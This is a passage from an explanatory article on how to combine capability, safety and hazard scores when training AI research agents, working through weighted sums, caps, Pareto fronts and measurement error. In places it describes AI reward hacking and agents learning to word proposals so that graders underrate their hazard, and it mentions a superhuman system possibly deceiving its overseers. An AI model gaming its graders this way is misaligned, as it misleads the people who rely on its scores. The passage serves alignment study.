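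2. The training algorithm updates the agent using the current value of λ.
3. If the batch's average hazard was above 4, λ goes up. If it was below 4, λ goes down, but never below zero.

The penalty therefore grows until the agent stays within the limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used this method to train a language model, with one model scoring how helpful its answers were and another scoring how harmful they were.

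Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers for a different purpose. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, and rewarded it with two automatic scores. One measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent. Raising either score improved the replies at first, as judged by separate metrics, and then made them worse. The researchers located these turning points and used them as limits. Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its original version while multipliers held both scores at their limits. It produced better replies than training on a fixed weighted sum, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long.

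The limits had to be accurate, since the replies were worse when Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too high or too low. Finding them took several training runs and access to the separate metrics that stood in for human judgment, although a variant that searched for the limits during a single run also did well. A lab that wanted to cap hazard would need a similar way to find the limit, but it couldn't test different limits by letting catastrophes happen.

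A multiplier also has a more basic weakness, which the five directions bring out. At any given moment, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum, so the oversight method can never come first. If λ is below 1.4, the training recipe scores highest. If λ is above 1.4, the interpretability tool does. The best policy that keeps average hazard at 4 proposes the training recipe 60% of the time and the interpretability tool 40% of the time:

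- average hazard: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4
- average capability: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2

This beats the oversight method's capability of 5 and stays within the limit, but most of the proposals have a hazard of 6. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of limit an "expected safety constraint" because it applies to the expected, or average, cost. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify certain harms wants a limit on each project.

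The agent may not settle on the 60–40 mix either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that some problems with limits have no fixed set of weights that produces an acceptable policy. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another. As the multipliers rise and fall, the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements only over time, so the final policy may break them if training stops at an arbitrary moment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers while the trained agent is at work. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the final policy provably converges.

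*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to bring the multiplier closer to a cap. It counts violations instead of averaging a score. An output counts as 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and the designer sets how often violations may happen. With a hazard limit of 4 and a permitted violation rate of 1%, the best policy proposes the oversight method 99% of the time and the training recipe 1% of the time. The policy can favour the oversight method because every violation counts as 1, however high its hazard score.

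Girgis and colleagues also found that the usual way of combining scores in GRPO interferes with multipliers. If the algorithm adds the terms and then divides the total by its spread, raising the penalty on one limit also changes the influence of every other term. They instead calculate a separate advantage for each term and then combine the advantages. This kept agents within their limits more reliably in a driving benchmark, a math task, and a grid world with lava and a battery that runs down. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach for robots, on the grounds that a fixed penalty makes the balance between task and safety too sensitive to a hand-picked weight.

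### The trouble with never trading

A strict order has a mathematical problem that the other two rules avoid. Debreu (1954) showed in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* that no formula can turn a strict order over continuous quantities into a single real number. A reward is a single real number, so this seems to rule out strict orders.

To see why, suppose such a formula existed. If two directions both have a hazard of exactly 2 and their safety scores are 3 and 8, the formula must give the second a higher number, which leaves a gap between their numbers. The same two safety scores leave a gap at every other hazard level, and the gaps can't overlap, because any direction with lower hazard must get a higher number than any with higher hazard. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more hazard levels than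 there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

In practice the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, describes the economist John Chipman's reply that a short list of utilities, read in order, represents these preferences perfectly well. The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues work from such a list. Graders also give scores from a finite scale, and a finite scale does allow a formula. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, this one reproduces the strict order exactly:

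reward = capability + 11 × safety − 121 × hazard

When the agent is trained on this reward, however, the large weight on hazard leaves differences in safety and capability with little effect. In the group of five, GRPO gives the interpretability tool an advantage of 1.26 and the benchmark refresh 1.04, so it pushes the agent nearly as strongly towards replacing old test questions as towards a tool with a safety score 5 points higher. If graders score to one decimal place, the weights grow to 101 for safety and 10,201 for hazard. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that tuning extreme weights wastes training data and still doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its priorities.

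Another objection concerns small probabilities. Suppose the interpretability tool had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming as hazardous as the training recipe. Its expected hazard would then be slightly above 1, and a strict order would prefer the benchmark refresh. Such an order violates the continuity condition that Bowling and colleagues rely on. Its supporters can answer that they reject continuity because it implies that some small enough chance of disaster is always worth taking. But every real project has some chance of going badly wrong, and under a strict order a proposal to do nothing, with a hazard of 0, would beat all five directions.

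Measurement error is a problem even when there is no risk of disaster. If a grader gives the benchmark refresh a hazard score of 0.9 instead of 1, the benchmark refresh wins despite being worse on both other terms. Scores with random errors almost never tie exactly, so when two directions have the same true hazard, the rule picks the one with the more favorable error, without using their safety scores.

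The tolerance in Skalse and colleagues' algorithm is meant to prevent this. With a tolerance of 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 1 count as equal, and the interpretability tool wins on safety again. But the tolerance has to be large compared with the errors. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark refresh still eliminates the interpretability tool about 36% of the time with a tolerance of 0.5. A tolerance of 3 reduces this to about 2%, but then a direction with a hazard of 4 can count as equal to one with a hazard of 1.

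### A cap with a noisy measure

Caps don't depend on ties, but errors can carry a dangerous direction under the limit. Suppose again that the measured hazard equals the true hazard plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A direction with a true hazard of 6 passes a cap of 4 only if the error is −2 or lower, which happens about 2.3% of the time. That sounds safe enough for one proposal. For 100 such proposals with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

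1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The problem would be worse with an agent that generates 100 ideas and keeps the best one that passes. Hazardous directions often have high capability, as the training recipe does, so one that passes by mistake is likely to rank first.

Random errors do less damage to a reward that averages over many proposals. Suppose a proposal earns its capability score if its hazard rating is below the cap, and zero otherwise. The training recipe then earns 9 about 2.3% of the time, or 0.2 on average. The oversight method's true hazard is exactly at the cap of 4, so it passes half the time and earns 2.5 on average, more than the interpretability tool's 2.0. The agent therefore won't learn to propose the training recipe because of random errors. Repeated errors are the danger in training, for example if a grader always underrates the hazard of proposals that use reassuring language.

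Designers can leave a safety margin by setting the working cap below the limit they care about. They can also grade each proposal several times and average the scores. If errors are independent, as assumed in the table, averaging four gradings halves the standard deviation and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter.

| Rule | Direction of hazard 6 passes | At least one of 100 passes | Oversight method passes |
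|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 4, one grading | 2.3% | 90% | 50% |
| Cap of 3, one grading | 0.13% | 13% | 16% |
| Cap of 4, four gradings | 0.003% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Cap of 5, sixteen gradings | 0.003% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

A margin alone blocks most of the dangerous proposals, but it also blocks the oversight method 84% of the time, and being able to choose that method was the main advantage of a cap. Repeated grading works better. With sixteen gradings, a designer can raise the cap to 5, which allows almost every oversight project and still blocks nearly everything with a hazard of 6.

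Language-model training has versions of both remedies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces a limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a fixed penalty only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. Its guarantee still covers the average answer rather than every answer, because a guarantee for every answer would make training depend on the worst violation and become brittle.

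Repeated grading reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent, and the same model may miss the same danger in all sixteen gradings. Suppose half of the error variance is common to every grading of a proposal. However many gradings the designer averages, the standard deviation of the error can't fall below about 0.71. At that minimum, a direction with a hazard of 6 would pass a cap of 4 about 0.23% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 such directions passes would be about 21%. To get below that, the designer would need graders that make different mistakes, such as human experts or models with different training.

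## The case for keeping the objectives separate

A weighted sum, a strict order and a cap all fix in advance which trade-offs the agent may make. People who favour keeping the objectives separate argue that this is a value judgement, and that neither the agent nor its engineers have any special standing to make it. They want the agent to report separate scores for each research direction's capability, safety and hazard, discard a direction only if another is better by everybody's standards, and let people choose from the rest.

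### Which directions survive

The Pareto front consists of the directions that no other direction *dominates*. Direction A dominates direction B if

capability(A) ≥ capability(B), safety(A) ≥ safety(B) and hazard(A) ≤ hazard(B)

and at least one of these inequalities is strict.

Of the five directions, only the benchmark refresh drops out, because the interpretability tool has more capability (2 to 1), more safety (8 to 3) and the same hazard. The training recipe stays because it has the highest capability, and the interpretability tool because it has the highest safety. Red-teaming stays because the only direction that matches its safety, the interpretability tool, has less capability. The oversight method is also on the Pareto front, so people have four directions to choose from.

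This test requires neither an exchange rate between the objectives nor well-made scales. If a grader switched from counting hazard in points to counting it in powers of ten, every comparison would come out the same and the front wouldn't change. The test therefore avoids the problem Smith and Dyer raise, of finding the right curve for each score.

The test assumes that people agree on whether a higher or lower score is better on each objective. For a developer who thinks less capability is better, the front contains only the interpretability tool and the benchmark refresh.

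### The "reward is enough" dispute

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) started the best-known argument over separate objectives. It proposed that all the abilities we call intelligence could arise from maximizing a single reward. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that got +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and learned openings, tactics and the balance of attack and defence without a separate goal for each. The paper says that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and it treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also solve.

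*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. A method that handles lists can therefore handle a single reward, but a method built for a single reward can't handle a list. The paper adds that some options don't come out best under any set of weights. It also argues that an agent trained on one number can't easily adapt when priorities change, because it never saw the separate rewards behind that number, while an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once.

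The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain how intelligence arises, and suspect that almost any reward would produce it in a rich enough world, even +1 for every round pebble collected. A developer wants to know which research a capable agent will choose, and that depends heavily on the reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

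Their argument about who should decide is the more relevant one here. The engineers who build a system are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and may not bear the responsibility for its use. People also disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so nobody should expect the designers of a reward to get it right first time. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle instead:

1. The system learns a set of policies that covers the possible preferences.
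2. An overseer selects one, knowing what the others would have offered.
3. The agent acts on it.
4. The overseer reviews the results and selects again, orders more training, or adds an objective that everyone had missed.

If the agent does something undesirable, the separate scores help reviewers tell a bad trade-off from a bad prediction, and they can correct a trade-off without retraining. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) supports part of this with experience from work on molecules and materials, where finding the right objectives takes trial and error. Vamplew and colleagues admit that this cycle of review and correction might fail with a superhuman system, which could deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

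Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas go further in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, arguing that precise trade-offs are impossible between values that people hold for their own sake. Yet their agents still combine the objectives into a single number. One of their rules turns each gain x into ln(x + 1) and each loss of size x into 1 − eˣ, then adds the results, so a gain of 2 counts as 1.1 and a loss of 2 as −6.4. In small grid worlds, agents using this rule learned faster than agents using an earlier method that put safety first up to a threshold. If hazard counts as a loss and the other terms as gains, the interpretability tool scores 1.6, the benchmark refresh 0.4 and the oversight method about −50. In this example the rule comes close to putting hazard first, so the value judgement lies in the choice of curve instead of the choice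 of weights.

### Finding a front

Finding the front in a finished list of scored proposals is easy. A computer compares every pair, which takes 10 comparisons for five proposals and about 500,000 for a thousand. Getting an agent to come up with good proposals all along the front is harder.

One method is to train under many weightings and discard the dominated results. With just three weights that vary in steps of a tenth and add up to 1, this already takes 66 training runs, one for each combination. An alternative is evolutionary search, in which a program makes altered copies of a population of candidates, scores them, and keeps those that no other candidate dominates.

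Both methods need a way to reach options like the oversight method, which no weighted sum selects. *Chebyshev scalarization* provides one. It takes the best available value on each term, here a capability of 9, a safety of 8 and a hazard of 1, and measures how far each direction falls short of it. The direction with the smallest worst shortfall wins:

score = max[ a × (9 − capability), b × (8 − safety), c × (hazard − 1) ]

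With all three weights at 1, the shortfalls are:

| Direction | Capability | Safety | Hazard | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Interpretability tool | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Oversight method | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Red-teaming | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Benchmark refresh | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The Chebyshev rule selects the oversight method because that method isn't very bad on any objective. On a graph, a weighted sum's contours are straight lines, while the Chebyshev rule's are right-angled corners, which can reach an option in a dent in the front. Other weights select the other options on the front. Doubling the weight on capability selects the training recipe, doubling the weight on safety selects red-teaming, and tripling the weight on hazard selects the interpretability tool.

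Awkwardly, though, removing a direction that was never going to be chosen can change which one wins under this rule. Without the training recipe, the best available capability falls from 9 to 5. The interpretability tool's largest shortfall is then 3 and the oversight method's is still 4, so the tool wins. Designers can prevent this by measuring shortfalls from the ends of the scales (10, 10 and 0), but then the oversight method and red-teaming tie at 6.

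### Agents that search for a front

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, use the Chebyshev rule to improve a coding agent. They keep the language model fixed and evolve its *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around it. The two objectives are functionality (the agent's code passes its tests) and security (the code blocks a known attack). The search covers a range of weightings and keeps the best harness so far for each weighting. In every round, a language model studies a harness's failures and edits the harness. The new version can replace up to two harnesses with similar weightings if it has a better Chebyshev score. At the end, Yu and colleagues pick the harness whose weaker score is highest, which is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights.

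On the 30 tasks used for the search, keeping the objectives separate raised the share of solutions that were both functional and secure from 46.7% to 76.7%. Selecting by a weighted sum gave 70.0%, and a hard limit gave 60.0%. The hard limit left security at 60.0%, only slightly above the starting 56.7%, because exceeding the limit doesn't improve a harness's chance of being selected.

The Chebyshev rule reached only 63.3% without two other features of the system, and Yu and colleagues attribute their lead to the combination. The front also offered little choice. In a run that tested the search by itself, the front held two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round one harness was best on both objectives. Keeping objectives separate matters most where they conflict, and they mostly did not conflict in secure coding.

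*MOAE* (2026) also separates the search for candidates from the decision about which to use. It describes an earlier system, AgentBreeder, that evolves teams of agents for both capability and safety.

The closest example for research directions is *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues, 2026), which mapped 99 aerodynamics papers onto a plane and scored 441 points on it as possible topics. Each point was scored on how near it is to a boundary between fields, how novel it is, how quickly the subject matter changes around it, and how well nearby papers support it. The researchers saw no scientific basis for merging these scores into one, so they kept the 19 points on the Pareto front. They dropped three with no novelty and had a language model write up examples from the remaining 16. When they instead picked the points farthest from any existing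 paper, the results had much weaker support. None of the four scores measures safety or hazard, so the study did not include the hardest trade-offs.

### When the list gets long

A front is useful only if people can read it, and it grows quickly as designers add terms. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 proposals with random, independent scores. With two terms, rank the proposals by the first. The proposal in place k is on the front only if it beats all k − 1 proposals above it on the second term, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore

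1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5

Similar reasoning puts about 29 proposals on the front with three terms, 76 with four and 157 with five. Google's Co-Scientist uses five criteria by default. Real scores aren't independent. The front has more proposals if the directions that score highest on capability are also the most hazardous, and fewer if projects that score well on one term tend to score well on the others. The map of aerodynamics had 19 points on its front, compared with about 55 for independent scores.

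The front also keeps extreme options. The training recipe would stay on it even with a hazard of 10, because nothing else matches its capability, so a lab in a hurry could still pick it. A proposal to do nothing would also stay, since no project has less hazard. People who would put hazard first can fairly object that listing a catastrophic project this way makes it look like one more reasonable choice. The obvious fix is to cap hazard before drawing up the front, but that means making one of the value judgements in advance.

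When the objectives are kept separate, someone still has to choose a research direction, and every choice implies an exchange rate between capability, safety and hazard. A sceptic can therefore say that the person choosing still uses a formula, and that separation only leaves it unstated.

Supporters answer that people can learn things from a short list that they can't learn from a single score. With weights of 1, the training recipe scores 4 and the benchmark refresh 3, so they look nearly alike. But the training recipe offers more capability than anything else on the list and does badly on safety and hazard, and nobody should pick the benchmark refresh while the interpretability tool is available. A manager who sees all three scores may also realize that the weights were wrong, which is hard to notice from a ranking.

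This reply seems right for big decisions, such as which of a few projects gets most of a lab's computing power. It also suggests shortening a long front by running the Chebyshev rule with five different weightings and showing people the winning directions, of which there are at most five. The designers still choose the weightings, but these affect only what people see first.

Existing research agents tend to judge objectives separately but then combine them. *Agon* (2026) has its reviewing agent judge an idea's likelihood of success and its impact separately, because such reviewers otherwise reject ideas that are unlikely to succeed but could have a large impact. A table then converts the two judgements into one priority. *TrustResearcher* (2025) first ranks ideas using fixed weights of 0.30 for novelty, 0.25 each for feasibility and impact, and 0.20 for clarity. A later review also produces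 a single score but keeps its components so that people can trace it.

### One number per update

Keeping the objectives separate is harder in training than in selection, because people can't choose from a Pareto front thousands of times a day. In the group of five, the training recipe has an advantage of about +1.7 on capability and −1.4 on safety, but a GRPO update can only make the recipe either more or less likely. Even Lu and colleagues add up each answer's weighted rewards before they update the model.

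Training at least doesn't have to fix a single set of weights. Lu and colleagues describe a family of methods that give the model the weights as input and vary them during training. Each update still combines the objectives into one number, but people can set the weights after training and see how the proposals change.

Agents that improve by rewriting code have more freedom, because they can read several scores at once. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) ranks harnesses by a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and cost, but the model that proposes changes receives all three scores and a detailed record of each run. When the model received only summary scores, measured safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754. This change also removed the detailed records, so the result doesn't show how much the separate scores helped.

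### Errors on the front

Dominance is a strict test, and small scoring errors can change its result. Suppose every score of the five directions has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark refresh then gets onto the front about 62% of the time, mostly because it ties with the interpretability tool on hazard and the errors can break that tie in its favor. The oversight method, which belongs on the front, drops off about 7% of the time. The problem is worse in a long list, because a single favorable error on one term is enough to put a poor proposal on the front.

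*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares five AI methods for generating research ideas by originality and feasibility. Four of the five were on the Pareto front with one underlying model and three with another, but the paper warns that these fronts are based on measured averages and that dominance was not statistically established. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which evolves safety harnesses for agents, allows for this kind of error. It draws plausible success rates for each candidate, based on how many tests it has had, and selects from the front of those draws, so one bad result doesn't rule out a candidate with few tests.

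This kind of sampling deals with bad luck but not with reward hacking, in which the search exploits the scoring. Yu and colleagues report a spurious result of 100% on all three of their measures, which they treat as a case of reward hacking. A candidate with perfect scores dominates every genuine one that falls short on any measure, so the front shrinks to that candidate and people have nothing left to choose between.

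## The case that measurement matters more than the formula

A proposal with falsely perfect scores would also win under the other rules, because it would have the highest weighted sum, nothing could beat it under a strict order, and it would pass any cap on hazard. Every rule relies on the scores being accurate, and training moves the agent towards whatever scores best, including proposals that score well only because the grader is wrong. Some people conclude that designers should put most of their effort into making the scores accurate and worry less about how to combine them.

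Measurement error, the difference between a score and the true value it is meant to estimate, can distort training in three ways. The highest score in a large batch often belongs to a proposal that the grader overrated by chance. An agent rewarded for what graders can measure may neglect qualities that are hard to measure. And an agent that writes its own proposals can learn what kind of writing graders overrate.

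### Lucky errors

Suppose three proposals are all worth exactly 0, and a grader scores them with random errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores will be about 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that proposal will expect about 0.85 on average and get 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even with an unbiased grader, because picking the highest score favors proposals with positive errors, and it grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment with 30 options at about 2.

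The effect shrinks when the real differences are large compared with the errors, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when the values are two apart. They had originally printed 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in their simulation.

A reward with several terms raises a further question, which is whose errors the winner carries. Suppose each term's true value varies between proposals with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader adds an independent, normally distributed error. If term i has weight wᵢ and an error with standard deviation sᵢ, the measured total is

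total = sum of wᵢ × (true valueᵢ + errorᵢ)

and the variance of that total is

V = sum of wᵢ² × (1 + sᵢ²)

When independent normal quantities add up to a known total, each one's expected contribution is proportional to its share of the variance. If the winning proposal has a total of T, the error on term i has therefore contributed, on average,

T × wᵢ² × sᵢ² / V

T and V are the same for every term, so each term's share of the winner's expected error is proportional to its squared weight times its error variance. The weight is squared because a heavily weighted error is more likely to decide which proposal wins and also adds more to that proposal's total.

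Now suppose capability is fairly easy to measure, with an error of 0.3, and safety is hard, with an error of 1.5. Hazard has an error of 1.0, and its sign is reversed so that a higher score means less danger. With equal weights of 1, V is 1.09 + 3.25 + 2.00 = 6.34, so the total has a standard deviation of 2.52. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's total is about 6.3.

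| Term | Winner's measured score | Real part | Error | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Safety | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Hazard, reversed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Total | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 100% |

The winning project is equally good on all three terms, but these scores would make a lab think it was exceptionally good on safety, because two thirds of its error comes from that term. Doubling the weight on safety raises that share to 89%. It raises the winner's true safety only from 1.0 to 1.25, while the true gains on the other two terms drop to about 0.6 each.

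Noise of this kind is wasteful, but the search still improves safety. The winner's true safety is one standard deviation above average when the agent picks from 100 proposals, and 1.3 when it picks from 1,000. True safety stays at 47% of the winner's measured safety however long the search goes on. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between measure and truth as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. Here the correlation is 0.69, and its square is 0.47, which is the share that is real. A correlation of 0.69 would look respectable in most validation studies, even though it means that more than half of the winner's measured safety is error.

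*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) draws the same conclusion about language models trained on a learned reward. If independent normal noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the measured reward. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose and then fell, so there must have been another problem too.

### Rare errors that are huge

Some of the errors may be very large. In the same example, suppose the safety grader also misreads a random 1% of proposals and scores them 20 points too high. If the agent picks the best of 10 proposals, probably none of them is misread, and the winner's real total is about 1.7. With 100 proposals, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misread. A misread proposal wins almost regardless of its quality, so the longer search lowers the winner's average real total to 1.3.

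Because all these mistakes are the same size, a search through 1,000 proposals would recover to about 1.8 by choosing the best of the misread ones. That recovery depends on mistakes having a maximum size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. They show that when errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the options that reach the required score falls back to the average of all options as that score rises. If the errors are light-tailed instead and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that reach the required score rises without limit.

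If the errors in the scores have light tails, huge errors are so rare that a very high total usually comes from a good proposal with a moderately lucky score. If the errors have heavy tails, a very high total most likely comes from a single enormous error, which gives no information about the proposal.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choice probabilities are from the original ones. Developers hope it will limit such damage, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail. When the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while doing no more good than the original model. These policies behave normally nearly all the time but very occasionally choose something that the grader enormously overrates.

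Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme version of this result. Research directions can be graded on a bounded scale, such as 0 to 10, where no score can be wrong by more than 10 points. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. When they searched for text with a high reward, they found only modest scores, on text that a language model would almost never write. However, their reassuring result for light tails requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are. A bounded scale also still allows the milder problem in the example, where a few gross mistakes make a longer search worse than a short one.

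*When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses "catastrophic" to mean only that the optimization achieves nothing. It notes that earlier research already covered cases in which pursuing one goal damages another.

### What the score leaves out

Economists have studied this problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks and an employer who can pay only for what it can measure. Paying more for one task draws the worker's attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would give up curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills tested. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. Incentives for a task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it for the worker's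 attention are harder to measure.

A poor safety measure is therefore a reason to reward a research agent less strongly for capability. Lowering only the weight on the safety term, because its scores are unreliable, makes the problem worse.

The comparison has limits. The workers in the model dislike effort and usually dislike risk, whereas an AI system may dislike neither. A fixed wage also has no obvious equivalent, since an AI system that gets the same reward for every proposal learns nothing. But a proposal does have limited computing power and staff time, so putting more into one objective leaves less for the others.

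Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A lab could similarly train one agent hard on capability research and let people choose the safety research. That protects the safety work from neglect, but people then have to decide how to split the lab's budget between the two.

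*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when the optimization continues indefinitely. The designer cares about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could score higher by reducing a neglected attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

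Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site begins with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which total 16. As the agent raises the first two, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. The agent then continues until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. That total is 14.1, lower than at the start, although the measured reward has risen throughout.

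The website in this example measures revenue and engagement without noise, so averaging sixteen measurements of each wouldn't help. The equivalent for a research agent might be a safety term that covers resistance to jailbreaks but not honesty. If weak proposals tend to be weak in every way, early training could improve both, and a designer who checked only at that stage would see no problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited under certain conditions, one of which is that a neglected attribute can sink low enough. In theory, people can avoid this loss by changing the reward at regular intervals in response to what the agent has done. To do so, they need to notice which unmeasured attribute is falling.

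### When the agent can raise the score itself

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating. The score went up, but the basic skills that the test was supposed to measure didn't improve, so the problem went beyond neglecting other subjects.

A research agent is in a good position to do this, because it writes the text that the graders read. It might describe an attack as a defensive study, leave out the step that makes a method dangerous, or promise safety benefits that nobody can check for years. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If proposals written this way score higher, training makes them more common.

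The formula does affect how much an agent gains from such wording. Suppose reassuring language lowers the measured hazard of the training recipe from 6 to 2. With weights of 1, the recipe's reward rises from 4 to 8, which is still below the interpretability tool's 9. Under a strict order, the recipe still loses to the two directions with a hazard of 1. But with a cap of 4 and capability as the next criterion, the recipe's reward rises from 0 to 9, and it wins. A cap therefore gives an agent a strong reason to understate a hazard score that is just above the limit, but little reason to understate one that is far from it.

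This only slightly weakens the claim that the formula hardly matters, because the weighted sum also fails if the agent can inflate its safety score by 2 points as well. An agent that keeps learning will tend to find whatever combination of small exaggerations increases its reward.

### A predictor that became worse than guessing

The best direct evidence about research proposals comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, which trained a model to suggest changes to the way small language models learn, such as a different learning-rate schedule. Testing every suggestion would have been too expensive, as the paper estimates that 25,600 test runs of one of its larger models would cost over $16 million. Instead, a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted how much each change would help, and the reward was based on that prediction. GPT-6 Sol stayed frozen, but it could read the results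 of 100 real experiments.

In one version of the training, those 100 records never changed. In the other, the researchers paused occasionally to run some of the agent's current proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the results to the records. Three of these rounds brought the total to 200 real runs, and a fourth brought it to 236.

To check the predictions, the researchers then ran four proposals in each of 60 research situations that hadn't appeared in training. They counted how often the predictor correctly ranked two proposals for the same situation, where guessing would score 50%. With fixed records, its accuracy fell from 72% after 16 training steps to 37% after 128. By then, 55% of the proposals this version encouraged were below their group's average, up from 18% early on. With updated records, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

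The two versions had trained different agents by that stage, so the updated predictor might have had easier proposals to judge. The researchers ruled this out by testing both sets of records on the same proposals, from the agent trained with updates. At step 128, accuracy was 44% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

One change to NanoChat, a family of small language models, explains much of the decline. It altered how much text the model processes between updates. The predictor predicted a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the reward scale, but the real effect was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, five of the seven proposals with this change in the first round of real tests made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change at −1.66, and its share fell to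 8%.

Ordinary noise can't account for an accuracy of 37%. If errors are normal and independent of true value, a higher score is always some evidence of a better proposal, so noise can lower accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Here the predictor overrated the same kind of change every time it saw one, and training steered the agent towards proposing more of those changes. The agent didn't tamper with the predictor or mislead it with clever wording.

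Even so, a faulty predictor was useful for a while. With 200 fixed records, chosen without regard to the agent's proposals, the trained agent's suggestions beat the standard recipe by an average of 14.76 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The untrained agent's suggestions were 7.94 thousandths worse than the recipe. Updating the records raised the trained agent's improvement to 17.06 thousandths. These results are from step 96, before the final drop in accuracy, and suggest that the damage depends on how long training continues.

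All of this concerns capability, the term that is easiest to check. The experiment included no safety or hazard term, so it can't show whether those would deteriorate sooner.

### Discounting noisy terms

Smith and Winkler's remedy for lucky errors is to treat each score as evidence instead of as the answer. A decision-maker starts with a belief about how good proposals usually are, and then moves towards the score by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. In the normal case, the size of that move is

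reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

In the example, the reliabilities are 1/1.09 = 0.92 for capability, 1/3.25 = 0.31 for safety and 1/2 = 0.50 for hazard. If the weights start out equal, multiplying each score by its reliability gives capability about three times the weight of safety.

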